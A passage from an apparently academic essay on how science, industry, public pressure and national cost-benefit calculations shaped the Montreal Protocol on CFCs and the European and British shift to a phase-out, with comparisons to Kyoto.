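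The timing gives the alarm theory some support. Talks on controls resumed in Geneva in December 1986 after a 17-month gap, and according to NASA, more countries were now ready to accept some limits. But the United States had wanted other countries to match its spray-can ban well before the ozone hole was discovered. Lee Thomas, who took over the EPA in January 1985, pushed for the toughest possible limits because of the risk of skin cancer.

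Grundmann believes that public concern drove the controls more than the assessments did. He found eight articles on ozone in the *New York Times* alone from the weeks before the Montreal meeting, but only two reports in the German press. The comparison fits his view, but it is thin evidence because it covers only two countries and the coverage may have been partly a result of policy. Winfried Lang, an Austrian diplomat at the talks, said the US delegation kept in constant touch with the media to build up public expectations and so put pressure on reluctant delegations, mostly European ones.

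The Reagan administration was itself divided. William Graham, the president's science adviser, wanted no regulation until scientists had resolved more of the uncertainty, while Thomas wanted to ban 95% of CFC production. In May 1987 newspapers quoted the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, as suggesting that people could simply wear hats, sunglasses and suntan lotion. After the suggestion drew ridicule, the administration settled on a 50% cut, which became the figure in the treaty.

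The alarm probably sped up the talks and made outright refusal harder to defend in public. It does not seem to have determined the size of the cut, which was a compromise reached in Washington between people who still disagreed about the danger.

Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the protocol on 16 September 1987. (NASA gives 43, but the Ozone Trends Panel's "more than 20" fits the lower number.) A second Antarctic expedition was under way at the time. Benedick says its preliminary results came out about two weeks after the signing, whereas NASA says Watson and his colleague Dan Albritton presented preliminary results to the delegates in Montreal. Both may be right if the scientists briefed the delegates before they told the public. In either case, the United States had proposed a 50% cut before the expedition began in August.

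### The expeditions and the Ozone Trends Panel

Watson sent a first team of 13 scientists to Antarctica in August 1986. While there, its leader, Susan Solomon, told reporters that the team suspected a chemical process. Supporters of the weather explanation objected that she had spoken too soon, and several published their criticisms that November.

The second expedition cost $10 million. It used a converted spy plane that could fly about 21 kilometres up, where the ozone was disappearing. The plane carried instruments to measure ozone and chlorine monoxide, the compound that forms each time a chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule. Ozone was lower where chlorine monoxide was higher. Neither rising air nor solar activity would account for so much active chlorine where the ozone was being lost. In October the team's leaders reported that Antarctica had lost nearly half its ozone within two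 months. They attributed the loss mainly to CFCs, with the weather making it worse.

Watson had also set up a panel in October 1986 to find out whether ozone was declining elsewhere. By then Heath was telling Congress that satellite data showed a worldwide loss of 4% in seven years, and Watson had testified that the evidence did not support this claim. The panel of more than 100 scientists reviewed published papers and also reanalysed nearly all the existing ground and satellite data, according to WMO's *Report of the International Ozone Trends Panel 1988* (1988).

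Neil Harris, then Rowland's doctoral student, took the decisive step with a simple calculation. Using the long record from Arosa in Switzerland, he worked out the average ozone for each month before and after 1970 and subtracted one from the other. He recalled in an interview with the historian Keynyn Brysse (*Neil Harris*, 2009) that the loss showed up mainly in winter. Earlier researchers had missed this pattern because they combined the months into a yearly figure and gave less weight to the winter readings, which varied more. Other members of the panel found that a part of the satellite instruments had degraded in orbit, which made the losses Heath had reported look too large.

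The panel announced its results in March 1988. Benedick says the results implicated CFCs "beyond dispute". Grundmann, citing Litfin, says the panel agreed that ozone was declining worldwide but did not agree on the cause. The panel's key findings partly support both accounts, because the panel reached different conclusions about Antarctica and the north.

The Ozone Trends Panel concluded that the weight of evidence "strongly indicates" that man-made chlorine was primarily responsible for the ozone loss over Antarctica. It also found that ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north had fallen by 1.7% to 3.0% between 1969 and 1986, and by 2.3% to 6.2% in the winter months. It said this loss "may be due wholly, or in part" to trace gases, primarily CFCs. The winter losses were on average larger than the models predicted, so the explanation was incomplete.

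Benedick therefore overstates the case for the north, and slightly for Antarctica. Grundmann's description fits the northern losses but omits the Antarctic finding, which was the panel's firmest conclusion about cause. The panel also did not establish a decline everywhere, because it considered the ground data inadequate for the tropics and most of the Southern Hemisphere.

### From a halving to a phase-out

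The Montreal Protocol covered eight chemicals, five of them CFCs and three of them halons, which are bromine gases used in fire extinguishers. In London in June 1990, its members replaced the partial cuts with complete phase-outs and added more chemicals:

| Chemicals | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Five main CFCs | Freeze, then a 50% cut by 1999 | Phase-out by 2000 |
| Three halons | Freeze from 1992 | Phase-out by 2000, except for essential uses |
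| Other CFCs | No controls | Phase-out by 2000 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | No controls | Phase-out by 2000 |
| Methyl chloroform | No controls | Phase-out by 2005 |

The percentages are relative to 1986 levels. NASA's history dates the 50% cut to 2000, but The Foreign Service Journal's *Climate Change Negotiations* (2010) gives 1999, which matches the treaty. Developing countries had ten extra years under both agreements, and in London governments created a fund to help them pay for compliance.

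The new science had made the 1987 target look far too weak. Benedick explains that chlorine in the stratosphere had reached three parts per billion and was still rising. Holding it at that level would have made the Antarctic hole permanent. To close the hole, governments had to reduce chlorine to about two parts per billion, the level of the early 1970s.

A 50% cut in emissions would not stop CFCs from building up in the atmosphere, because they last so long. If a gas stays in the air for about a century and the atmosphere already holds twenty years' worth of emissions, natural processes remove about 1% of that stock each year, which equals a fifth of one year's emissions. Halving emissions would still add half of the earlier annual amount each year, so the stock would keep growing. Emissions would have to fall by 80% to hold the stock steady, and by more to shrink it.

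The list of controlled chemicals grew for the same reason. Once governments were aiming for a level of chlorine rather than a cut in CFCs, any long-lived chemical that carried chlorine into the stratosphere made the target harder to meet, including carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. The treaty's new expert panels had combined their findings in a synthesis report, which was the basis for the London negotiations, according to The Foreign Service Journal. This is probably the clearest influence of science in the sequence, since the evidence affected both how far governments cut and which chemicals they included.

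Costs were changing too, so the evidence was not the only influence. After the Trends Panel's report, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs once substitutes were available. The twelve countries of the European Community decided early in 1989 to phase out the chemicals by the end of the century. President Bush quickly endorsed the phase-out, but only if industry could find alternatives.

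### Who came to agree, and on what

Scientists were the first to agree, though only on the narrow point that man-made chlorine was the main cause of the Antarctic hole. Specialists from many countries, including some from the industry, accepted this less than three years after Farman's paper. The industry's trade association had helped pay for both expeditions, and an industry scientist worked on the Trends Panel. The specialists agreed much less about the north, where far more people live. The harm to health was also still a prediction, since the few measurements available during the negotiations showed less ultraviolet light reaching the ground, not more.

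It is harder to tell what governments believed. Those that signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 accepted the same 50% cut, but they had bargained over the figure, and a government could accept it whether it thought the danger was grave or doubtful. Benedick recalls that most governments outside the main producing countries were unaware of the problem or indifferent to it. Many joined later, but that is weak evidence of what they believed, because the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

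The changes of position after March 1988 are better evidence that scientific assessment changed states' beliefs about risk. In September 1987, the United States and the European Community both settled for a 50% cut in CFCs. Scientists then identified the cause of the ozone hole, and by March 1989 both parties wanted to eliminate CFCs. Falling costs may explain part of this change. The European shift is still more striking, because the Community had been the main opponent of controls during the negotiations.

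## Why the European Community reversed its position on CFCs in 1988 and 1989

The European Community resisted controls on CFCs during the Montreal Protocol negotiations, but eighteen months after signing the protocol, it wanted the whole world to give CFCs up. If scientific evidence ever changed a government's mind about ozone, the change should be visible in this reversal. Britain is the easiest place to look for it, because MPs questioned ministers about CFCs every few weeks and the prime minister's files on the subject have been open since 2016.

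### What the Community had to lose

The twelve member states made about 400,000 tonnes of CFCs a year out of a world total of 1.1 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *W. Europeans to Ban Gases Destroying Ozone Layer*. Industry figures in Hansard (1988), the official record of the British Parliament, show that the Community produced 438,000 tonnes of the four main types in 1986 and sold 307,000 tonnes internally, leaving roughly 30% for export.

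Each of the big three countries had a large producer to protect: ICI in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in West Germany. Gordon Oakes, the local MP, told the Commons in July 1988 that ICI's Runcorn works was the biggest CFC plant in Britain and probably in Europe (Hansard). Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, a study of the chemical companies' part in the treaty. Hoechst had less at stake, since CFCs brought in only about 0.5% of its turnover.

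The Community's favoured form of control suited these companies. In 1980 it had capped its members' capacity to make CFC-11 and CFC-12 and required cuts in the use of CFCs in spray cans, and it later offered a capacity cap as the model for a treaty. European plants were running well below capacity, so output could have grown for years before reaching the cap. In 1988 British ministers were still making the reasonable argument that a limit on supply covers every use, whereas a ban on spray cans leaves refrigerator makers free to use more CFCs. That argument supports a tight limit, which the Community had not proposed.

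Britain had also wanted 90% ratification before the protocol took effect. Allan Roberts, who spoke for the Labour opposition in the July debate, said this would have given the Soviet Union a veto. The junior environment minister, Colin Moynihan, confirmed that Britain had taken roughly this position but denied that it had argued for smaller cuts than the rest of the Community.

West Germany was already less resistant to CFC controls. Its spray-can makers had agreed to a schedule of cuts before the Montreal Protocol, while Britain and France, according to Falkner, continued to slow the Community down after it had signed.

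### Britain's move to 85%

The Ozone Trends Panel's report of March 1988 did not change British policy at once. On 18 May, according to Hansard, Moynihan was still citing the previous September's scientific consensus that halving CFC consumption and freezing halons should prevent significant ozone loss.

The next report came from the government's own advisers, the Stratospheric Ozone Review Group. The Department of the Environment and the Meteorological Office had set up this panel of British scientists in 1985. On 14 June 1988 it released a summary of its second report early. According to Hansard, the main conclusions were that CFCs were now "virtually certain" to be the cause of the Antarctic hole, and that ozone loss would probably get worse unless countries cut emissions greatly or phased them out.

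Ministers welcomed the summary but kept their policy. When an MP asked on 20 July whether the government would support an 85% cut, Moynihan replied that it would be a great mistake to be so stringent that the treaty lost major signatories such as the Soviet Union. His answer, recorded in Hansard, was about what other countries would accept and did not dispute the science.

On 3 October the group published its full report, and the government announced the same day that worldwide emissions must fall by at least 85%. The government began pressing the rest of the Community to agree, according to a later answer in Hansard.

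Scientists had calculated that emissions of CFC-11 would have to fall by 77%, and those of CFC-12 by 85%, to stop chlorine concentrations in the atmosphere from rising, according to Hansard for 9 December. The government adopted the higher figure as its target, although it could have chosen another. The Nordic countries, for example, were aiming for more than 90% by 1995. The government's use of the scientists' figure is strong evidence that the assessment influenced its policy.

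It copied selectively, though. A court transcript on the campaign website McSpotlight (1994) quotes the group as calling a phase-out of the main chemicals the "only way" to prevent further ozone loss and let the atmosphere recover. Ministers had chosen to stop the damage from getting worse rather than to undo it. Scientists could tell them what each cut would achieve, but ministers still had to decide how much ozone to restore.

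The timing of the October decision is harder to explain than the 85% figure. MPs had been quoting that figure since at least July, so the decision did not follow a new discovery. Ministers had said they would wait for the full report, and they may simply have done so. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister and a chemist by training, had also begun to take up the subject, and gave a speech on the environment to the Royal Society a few days before the announcement.

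Cheap substitutes for spray-can gases were available throughout, so they cannot explain the change between July and October. Spray cans accounted for about 60% of British CFC use, and by July the manufacturers had promised to abandon CFCs in all but essential products by the end of 1989. If about a tenth of sprays still used CFCs, the switch alone would cut national consumption by 54%, more than the Montreal Protocol required by 1999, so the promise made an 85% cut look much more achievable.

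The private files suggest a further motive. The environment secretary, Nicholas Ridley, wrote to Thatcher on 7 November about a proposed international conference on CFCs. According to the archive's summary of his minute, in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Environmental Affairs* (2016), the aim was to "gain credit for environmental leadership". Ministers could have wanted this credit while also believing that CFCs were dangerous.

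Perks (1989), a briefing that Thatcher's press office prepared for a BBC interview, includes Jonathon Porritt's view of her conversion. Porritt, the director of Friends of the Earth, had no reason to flatter her, but he thought she had read the evidence on ozone and the greenhouse effect as a scientist and that it "clearly moved her". He also thought she was under pressure at home and saw a chance to compete with Mikhail Gorbachev as an international statesman.

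At a meeting of the Community's environment ministers on 24 November, Britain proposed a worldwide cut of 85% in CFCs by the turn of the century. Most member states supported the proposal, according to Hansard's *ozone layer*.

### The push from West Germany

West German politicians wanted to go further. From late 1987, Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against Hoechst and companies that used CFCs. According to Falkner, the spray-can makers gave in quickly and other users followed. In late 1988 a parliamentary commission called for a 95% cut, and in December Hoechst responded by supporting an eventual phase-out.

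The company could do this with little harm to its business because it was moving out of low-profit bulk chemicals, and its own CFC reductions were already three years ahead of the protocol's second stage. Managers also did not want more bad publicity about CFCs, which made up half a per cent of its sales.

The West German government adopted a plan to cut CFC use by 95% by 1995 and asked the whole Community to adopt the same date. The European Commission, the Community's executive, proposed 1997. According to Falkner, Britain, France and Spain argued for a phase-out in 2000. Britain must have reached that position during the ministers' meeting, because its policy beforehand was still an 85% cut.

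### The agreement of 2 March and the London conference

The Perks briefing, dated 28 February 1989, gives the British position as an 85% cut. The environment ministers who met in Brussels two days later had also expected to settle on that figure. According to Hansard, they agreed instead to cut by at least 85% as soon as they could and to aim for a full phase-out by the end of the century. The Los Angeles Times called the agreement a "surprise pact".

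Lord Caithness, the minister who represented Britain, told reporters that the agreement was a "quantum leap forward". The next day Charles Powell, Thatcher's private secretary, sent her a note headed "CFCs", which the Margaret Thatcher Foundation summarises as "Caithness ambushed during Environment Council discussions". On 6 March the government told Parliament that the agreement followed "the initiative of the United Kingdom".

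These statements are not quite contradictory, because Britain had started the push for a stronger treaty in November and other governments then took it further than Britain had planned. But the public version leaves out the most relevant fact, that Britain accepted the phase-out under pressure from its partners.

It is not clear who ambushed Caithness. A British telegram about the same meeting criticised the French and Dutch, but its title refers to a French environmental initiative, probably the rival conference in The Hague that month. The complaint may therefore have had nothing to do with CFCs. The idea of a phase-out was also not new in London. Ridley's office had already stressed "action toward a CFC-free world" in planning the British conference, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Conference on the Ozone Layer* (2016). Caithness may have been caught out more by the proposed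 date for a phase-out than by the goal itself.

Britain's stated policy then changed within days. On 6 March Thatcher told an MP that the government aimed to eliminate CFCs as quickly as possible (Hansard). Her schedule explains the change better than new science does. She was about to open a conference on saving the ozone layer, and could hardly have done so three days after blocking an agreement to protect it. The latest scientific news, a February warning that conditions over the Arctic were right for large ozone losses, was already out when her staff wrote 85% into the briefing.

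Representatives of 118 countries attended the London conference from 5 to 7 March. In her opening remarks, published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, Thatcher credited the British Antarctic Survey's discovery of the ozone hole with bringing them together. The government also had a commercial message. Caithness had said in November, according to Hansard, that the conference should show that industry had developed new products or soon would. The agenda in Hansard lists a speaker from Atochem in the first session, along with Rowland, Farman and Watson.

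Delegates negotiated nothing at the conference, but by its end more than twenty additional countries had agreed to join the protocol. In May the treaty's members met in Helsinki and endorsed the Community's call to eliminate CFCs by the end of the century, as Hansard reports. The declaration was not binding, but it meant that when negotiators began work on the amendments adopted in London in 1990, they were no longer arguing about whether to end CFC production, only about how and when to do so.

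### Telling the explanations apart

Four explanations of the reversal are plausible, and each leads one to expect something different:

| What changed the Community's position | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The findings of 1988 persuaded ministers | Governments move soon after new findings, and their targets match the scientists' calculations |
| Producers saw a market for substitutes | Governments move after their own producers do, and choose dates that suit them |
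| Voters and campaigners made refusal costly | The countries with the strongest campaigns move first, starting with goods that people buy in shops |
| The United States applied pressure | The Community follows Washington, and goes no further than it must to protect its trade |

American pressure is the weakest explanation for the reversal. It probably helped persuade the Community to sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987, when members of Congress were proposing to bar imports from countries without comparable controls. The protocol's own trade restrictions applied to countries outside it, so they gave the Community a reason to join but no reason to go beyond a 50% cut. The Community also backed a phase-out in March 1989, one day before President Bush announced his support for one, and in 1990 it wanted to finish by 1997, while the United States and Japan preferred 2000.

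Falkner argues that corporate decisions did more than politics or science to turn the debate towards a complete phase-out, beginning with DuPont's endorsement of one in March 1988. The dates support a weaker claim about producers' influence in Europe. Hoechst endorsed a phase-out in December 1988, only after the parliamentary commission had called for a 95% cut. It announced its 1995 deadline in April 1989, too late to have influenced the ministers in March.

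The producers' influence is clearer in how fast governments were willing to phase out CFCs. The leading substitute for CFCs in refrigerators was HFC-134a, which contains no chlorine. In 1988 companies did not expect to make it in commercial quantities before 1993. A year later DuPont was promising production by the end of 1990, with ICI a few months behind. In the rule p × D > c, the expected cost of a phase-out, c, was therefore falling while ministers were deciding.

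In *Press Conference closing London Saving the Ozone Layer Conference*, Thatcher said there was "no point in statutory measures yet", because the substitutes first had to be on the market. When a questioner objected that the science ought to determine how fast countries gave up CFCs, she answered that making speeches would not produce results in the laboratory.

A government could have supported the policy without believing the science, as did Oakes, the MP whose constituency included the Runcorn works. In the July debate he said he was not convinced that CFCs had caused the Antarctic hole, which for all anyone knew might have existed for a million years. He still called the plans to carry out the protocol reasonable, because they gave ICI time to develop a substitute. ICI was spending £3 million a year on expanding its pilot plant nearby, and he hoped the company would make the new product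 in his constituency.

Public opinion may well explain West Germany's change of position, because the campaign there was strong and the government asked for the earliest date. In both West Germany and Britain, change also began with spray cans, which would fit with pressure from shoppers. Thatcher said at the press conference that "public opinion is really leading the way", but in her *Speech to Ozone Layer Conference* in June 1990 she spoke of "our success in convincing public opinion". The clearest sign that a British government could lose votes over the environment came only afterwards, when the Green Party won about 15% of the vote in the European elections of June 1989.

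The scientific findings best explain Britain's move from a 50% cut to an 85% cut. The government's advisers produced the 85% figure, ministers had said they would wait for the report, and they adopted the figure the day the report came out. The findings explain the later move to a full phase-out much less well, at least in Britain. The government knew the case for a phase-out in October but did not adopt one until its partners forced a decision in March.

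These influences also affected one another, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. Companies would have had little reason to develop a more expensive substitute if nobody had feared for the ozone layer, and DuPont's managers attributed their decision to the scientific evidence. Campaigners relied on the same evidence. The research may therefore have influenced ministers who never read it, through chemical companies' investment plans or the labels on deodorant cans.

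The agreement of 2 March is weak evidence that the twelve governments had come to share a belief about the risk. The British files show that the government took the danger seriously and was also watching its reputation and ICI's progress, but they are not evidence of what ministers in Paris or Madrid thought. Governments' later actions suggest that national industries still mattered a great deal. Some of the substitutes, known as HCFCs, also damage the ozone layer, though less than CFCs do. ICI had concentrated on chlorine-free HFCs, while Atochem had also invested in HCFCs. When the treaty's members discussed phasing out HCFCs in the early 1990s, most of the Community wanted an early date, but France did not.

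## How national damage and the cost of cutting emissions predicted positions

France's resistance to an early end for HCFCs is easy to understand, since Atochem had invested in them. In *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (1994), the political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta turned this sort of reasoning into a theory. They argued that a state's ecological vulnerability and abatement cost largely predict its position in environmental negotiations. Ecological vulnerability is how much harm the state expects from the problem, and abatement cost is what it would have to spend to cut the emissions responsible.

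### Pushers, draggers and the states in between

Rating each of these as low or high gives four kinds of state:

| | Low ecological vulnerability | High ecological vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low abatement cost** | Bystander | Pusher |
| **High abatement cost** | Dragger | Intermediate |

Pushers face severe damage and can cut emissions cheaply, so they should demand strict rules. Draggers face little damage and high costs, so they should resist. Bystanders can cut cheaply but face little damage, while intermediates face severe damage but would find cuts expensive, so both should take positions between those of pushers and draggers. If engineers find a cheaper way to cut emissions, draggers and intermediates should become more willing to accept strict rules.

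The scheme sorts states by national damage (D) and the cost of cutting emissions (c), two of the terms in the rule p × D > c. It does not treat p, the probability that the harm is real, as a separate variable.

For the ozone talks, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta used skin cancer rates as a sign of vulnerability. This is reasonable because populations where skin cancer is already common would probably suffer most from stronger ultraviolet light. But skin cancer also has other causes, and there were too few countries to separate them statistically. For acid rain, they used maps of critical loads, the amounts of acid that an ecosystem can absorb without damage. They expressed abatement costs as a share of national income to compare large and small economies.

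Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002) report in *National Self-interest* that most states behaved as predicted on ozone. Finland, Norway and Sweden acted like pushers, proposing international limits on CFCs as early as 1983. But the scheme classed West Germany as a dragger and the United States as an intermediate, and both came to support large cuts before the negotiations ended.

The scheme did worse on acid rain. In the 1980s European governments negotiated a protocol that required them to cut sulphur emissions by 30%, a figure they chose for political rather than ecological reasons. The scheme explained the pushers well, but states in all three other groups mostly did little. Britain refused to sign partly because Margaret Thatcher overruled the Department of the Environment, which was willing.

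West Germany's costs of protecting the ozone layer may have been lower than expected for a country with a large chemical industry, because its spray-can makers had agreed to a schedule of cuts before the Montreal Protocol. The American case points to a flaw in how Sprinz and Vaahtoranta measured costs. They rated each country's costs as high or low relative to those of other countries, but a government deciding whether to act compares its costs with its own benefits, and it can gain enormously even if its costs are higher than its neighbours'.

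### What the two treaties were worth to the United States

The American figures that Sunstein gives for the two protocols are very far apart. All are in billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for Montreal and 1990 prices for Kyoto:

| | Montreal, all members comply | Montreal, US acts alone | Kyoto, all members comply | Kyoto, US acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the US | 3,575 | 1,373 | 12 | 0 |
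| Costs to the US | 21 | 21 | 325 | 325 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 | −313 | −325 |

The Montreal figures are EPA estimates reported in a book by the economist Scott Barrett. The agency expected more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165 if nobody controlled CFCs, and about 200,000 if countries halved CFCs. Sunstein compiled the Kyoto figures from *Warming the World* (2000), by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who estimated that the protocol would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. The zero for acting alone is Sunstein's own rough assumption.

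He uses the EPA's figures to argue that acting alone on ozone would have been worth the cost to the United States, though most of the benefit would have come in the early decades. The EPA expected the ozone layer to shrink by 15.7% by 2050 without controls, and by 10.4% if only the United States acted. By 2100, the loss would have been 50% without controls and 49% with American action alone, because other countries' emissions were growing. With the protocol, the loss by 2100 would have been 1.2%. The United States could therefore justify acting alone but still had a lot to gain from a treaty.

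These estimates are not very reliable. Sunstein also gives rough worldwide figures from a 1997 Canadian study, which put the benefits of the Montreal Protocol at about $1.1 trillion, less than a third of what the EPA expected for the United States alone. The Canadian figures stop at 2060, which may explain much of the gap. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefits of the United States acting alone by a factor of sixty, the policy would still have paid for itself.

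This helps to explain why the United States did not need to wait for scientific proof. If the theory about CFCs was right, and controls would then save the country $1,373 billion, acting alone at a cost of $21 billion was worthwhile as long as the theory had more than about a 1.5% chance (21/1,373) of being right. An official who thought the chemists were probably wrong could still have supported controls.

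For Kyoto, the same calculation gives a threshold of 325/12, or about 27. Since this is far above 1, greater certainty that people were warming the planet could not have made the protocol worthwhile. That would have required a higher estimate of the damage, a cheaper way to cut emissions or a more effective treaty. Nordhaus and Boyer's cost estimates ranged from $91 billion if all countries could trade emission permits to $852 billion if none could, but even the lower figure is well above the $12 billion of benefits.

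### Whether officials acted on the figures

There is good evidence that such calculations mattered for ozone. Benedick, whom Sunstein quotes, called a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers "a major break" in the Reagan administration's internal dispute. The study found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than controls would cost, whether by industry's estimate or the EPA's. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, also concludes that economic arguments played a significant part in the decision to lead the international effort.

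On Kyoto, however, Daniel Magraw, a government official from 1992 to 2001, drew on his own experience to deny that any commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis played a strong role in American climate policy. He made the argument in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, his 2008 reply to Sunstein. Agencies approached such analysis in different ways, and the Clean Air Act forbade the EPA to base decisions on it. Magraw blames the outcome on a Congress hostile to regulation, an administration with close ties to the oil industry and a Senate that was refusing to ratify environmental treaties in general. For example, the Senate had not approved the Law of the Sea convention, which industry, environmental groups, the security establishment and two presidents all wanted.

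Magraw's title comes from a White House ceremony in 2001, where one of his staff asked George W. Bush why he would not sign Kyoto. According to three people present, Bush said that it wouldn't be cool. Magraw admits that this could mean almost anything.

He also argues that the uncertainties about climate change make any cost-benefit analysis of Kyoto meaningless. Nobody can put a reliable price on a shift in the Gulf Stream, for example. Governments also meant the protocol as a first step, because developing countries would not accept limits until rich countries had shown they would cut their own emissions. These points are a good reason not to base policy on the figures, but they barely weaken Sunstein's explanation, which requires only that officials thought the treaty was a bad deal. In 1997 the Senate unanimously asked the president not to accept limits that would harm the economy or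 exempt developing countries. That fits Sunstein's account, though senators could have reached this view without relying on economic analysis.

The Law of the Sea example is a stronger objection, because if the Senate was holding back treaties that most interested parties considered beneficial, it might have held back Kyoto too, even if the figures had been better.

Peter Orszag, then director of the US Congressional Budget Office, and his colleague Terry Dinan accept that perceived costs and benefits matter, but they argue in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the damage estimates almost hide the possibility of catastrophe. Nordhaus and Boyer had asked experts how likely warming was to destroy a quarter of the world's income, and then converted the answer into a smaller, certain loss. A 2% chance of losing 25% of income, for instance, becomes a sure loss of 0.5%. By contrast, people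 who buy fire insurance pay more than their expected loss to avoid ruin. Orszag and Dinan suggest that governments might see a much stronger interest in cutting emissions if they viewed the cuts as insurance.

### Why DuPont came to support controls

The cost of phasing out CFCs depended on a few chemical companies. According to Falkner, thirteen producers from around the world founded joint programmes in 1987 and 1988 to test substitutes. DuPont, the largest, had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s. It revived this research in 1986 and spent more than $30 million on it in 1988 and $45 million in 1989.

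In 1986 DuPont also began to support an international limit on the growth of CFC emissions. Around the same time, a coalition of about 500 American producers and users of CFCs dropped its opposition to international regulation, according to *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003). DuPont still maintained that CFCs posed no imminent hazard. It did not promise to stop making them until March 1988, after the Ozone Trends Panel had reported.

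A producer may want regulation when the substitute costs more than the original. Suppose a refrigerator manufacturer can buy a CFC for $1 or a safer chemical for $3. As long as the CFC is legal, hardly anyone will buy the substitute, and a company that spends millions developing one will lose its money. If governments restrict CFCs, the same research can give the company a large share of a new market. But the restriction has to apply almost everywhere, or rivals abroad will keep selling the cheap product. DuPont warned that as many countries as possible needed to join a phase-out, so that production would not move to those outside it.

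DuPont's motives remain uncertain. Sunstein thinks it probably wanted to protect its reputation, especially as CFCs were not very profitable. He also thinks American producers saw an advantage over foreign rivals in selling substitutes. European officials suspected that the Americans had already developed substitutes in secret. The spending figures count against the strongest version of this suspicion, because a company with a finished product would have had less reason to keep raising its research budget.

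The 1978 American ban on CFC spray cans gave the government and industry another reason to want common rules. American companies had given up most of their spray-can market while European companies kept theirs, so Europe overtook the United States as the main source of CFC emissions. In 1983 the United States began asking other countries to ban CFC sprays too. As Sunstein points out, a treaty banning them would have required nothing new of Americans while protecting them from other countries' emissions.

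The American position became stricter while forecasts of ozone loss were falling. In 1982, members of the US delegation said that they would not have banned the sprays if they had known in 1977 what they knew by then. A year later, the government was urging other countries to adopt the same ban. New leadership at the EPA contributed to the change, but greater alarm about the science can hardly explain it.

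Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found that the wish to sell cleaner technology also led countries to favour strict rules on acid rain. A single figure for abatement cost can be misleading in such cases, because a regulation that is expensive for a country's consumers may be profitable for its manufacturers.

### Whether states would have cut CFCs anyway

If the Montreal Protocol served the national interest of many of its members, they might have made the same cuts without it. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, tested this idea by asking whether countries' cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s were consistent with Nash behaviour, in which each state does what is best for itself given what the others do.

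The theory makes a prediction about income. Suppose that each state divides its income, I, between its own consumption, x, and spending on CFC cuts, q, and that all states have the same tastes. Because they all share one ozone layer, every state that contributes will settle on the same level of x and spend the rest on cuts:

q = I − x

Cuts should therefore rise linearly with national income. States have different tastes, so Murdoch and Sandler allowed for some of the differences. They found a nearly linear relationship, which became linear once they removed possible outliers. The extent of a country's political and civil freedoms also made a significant difference, and its latitude made a marginal one. In an earlier working paper, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, they reported that income and two such taste variables explained most of the variation in cuts.

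This fits a pessimistic theory of treaties that Barrett and other economists developed in the early 1990s. A treaty will attract many members only if cuts are cheap compared with the benefits, but then most countries would make the cuts without a treaty. On this view, the Montreal Protocol mostly recorded what states were already going to do.

Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, objects that most of the emissions figures in the dataset Murdoch and Sandler used were estimates. These showed larger cuts than countries reported to the UN Environment Programme, and the estimation method seems to have created a false link between cuts and income. This could happen if a compiler filled in missing emissions partly from the size of each economy, because richer countries would then appear to make bigger cuts whatever they really did. When Wagner repeated the analysis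 with the reported figures, he rejected the straight-line relationship.

Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that policymakers could respond only to the information available at the time, which was the dataset the study had used. This is a fair defence of using the data to represent what a government believed about other countries' cuts, but it is much less convincing for the figures on a country's own cuts, which the study tries to explain.

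World production also fits poorly with the idea that states were already solving the problem. Auffhammer and his colleagues calculate that output of the two main CFCs fell by about 3.5% a year from 1975 to 1982, then grew by about 6% a year from 1983 to 1987. They suspect that producers raised output partly because a treaty was coming, since a higher starting level would make a percentage cut easier to meet. They find signs of this behaviour using a model, but it treats the whole world outside the United States as a single player and has only five years of data for the crucial period.

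In *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, Swanson and Mason (2002) used data on about 30 countries from 1976 to 1988, before the protocol took effect, to estimate how CFC production changed as countries grew richer. Production rose with income per head up to about $16,000, in 1986 dollars, and then fell. Few developing countries were near that level. They projected the pattern forward and found that, without the protocol, world production would have tripled over fifty years. In *A Kuznets curve analysis of ozone-depleting substances* (2003), they attribute the expected rise to the poorest countries.

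Their projection also has a weakness, in that it assumes governments would have behaved the same way after 1988 as before, even though scientists identified the cause of the ozone hole only at the end of the earlier period. Some governments might have made cuts earlier once they knew more. But it seems very unlikely that poor countries would have given up cheap refrigerants on their own. Rich countries may well have made many of their early cuts out of self-interest, while the protocol and its fund did most to prevent growth elsewhere.

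Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, tested whether governments' decisions to ratify the Montreal Protocol depended on one another, and rejected free-riding as an explanation. This does not prove that governments would have cut emissions without a treaty, since the protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

### The same two variables in the climate talks

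Britain resisted a strict ozone treaty but supported cuts in greenhouse gases, while the United States did the opposite. A lasting national attitude to the environment or to scientific advice therefore does not easily explain either country's position. Costs and benefits explain it better, at least for the United States.

The more systematic tests give weaker support. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta describe a 1995 study by Ian Rowlands, *Explaining National Climate Change Policies*, which applied their scheme to 24 countries. Rowlands measured vulnerability by the likely effects of sea-level rise and of climate change on farming. He estimated costs from earlier studies and filled gaps using each country's future energy needs and scope for switching fuels. He then predicted whether each country would press for an agreement, resist one or remain passive.

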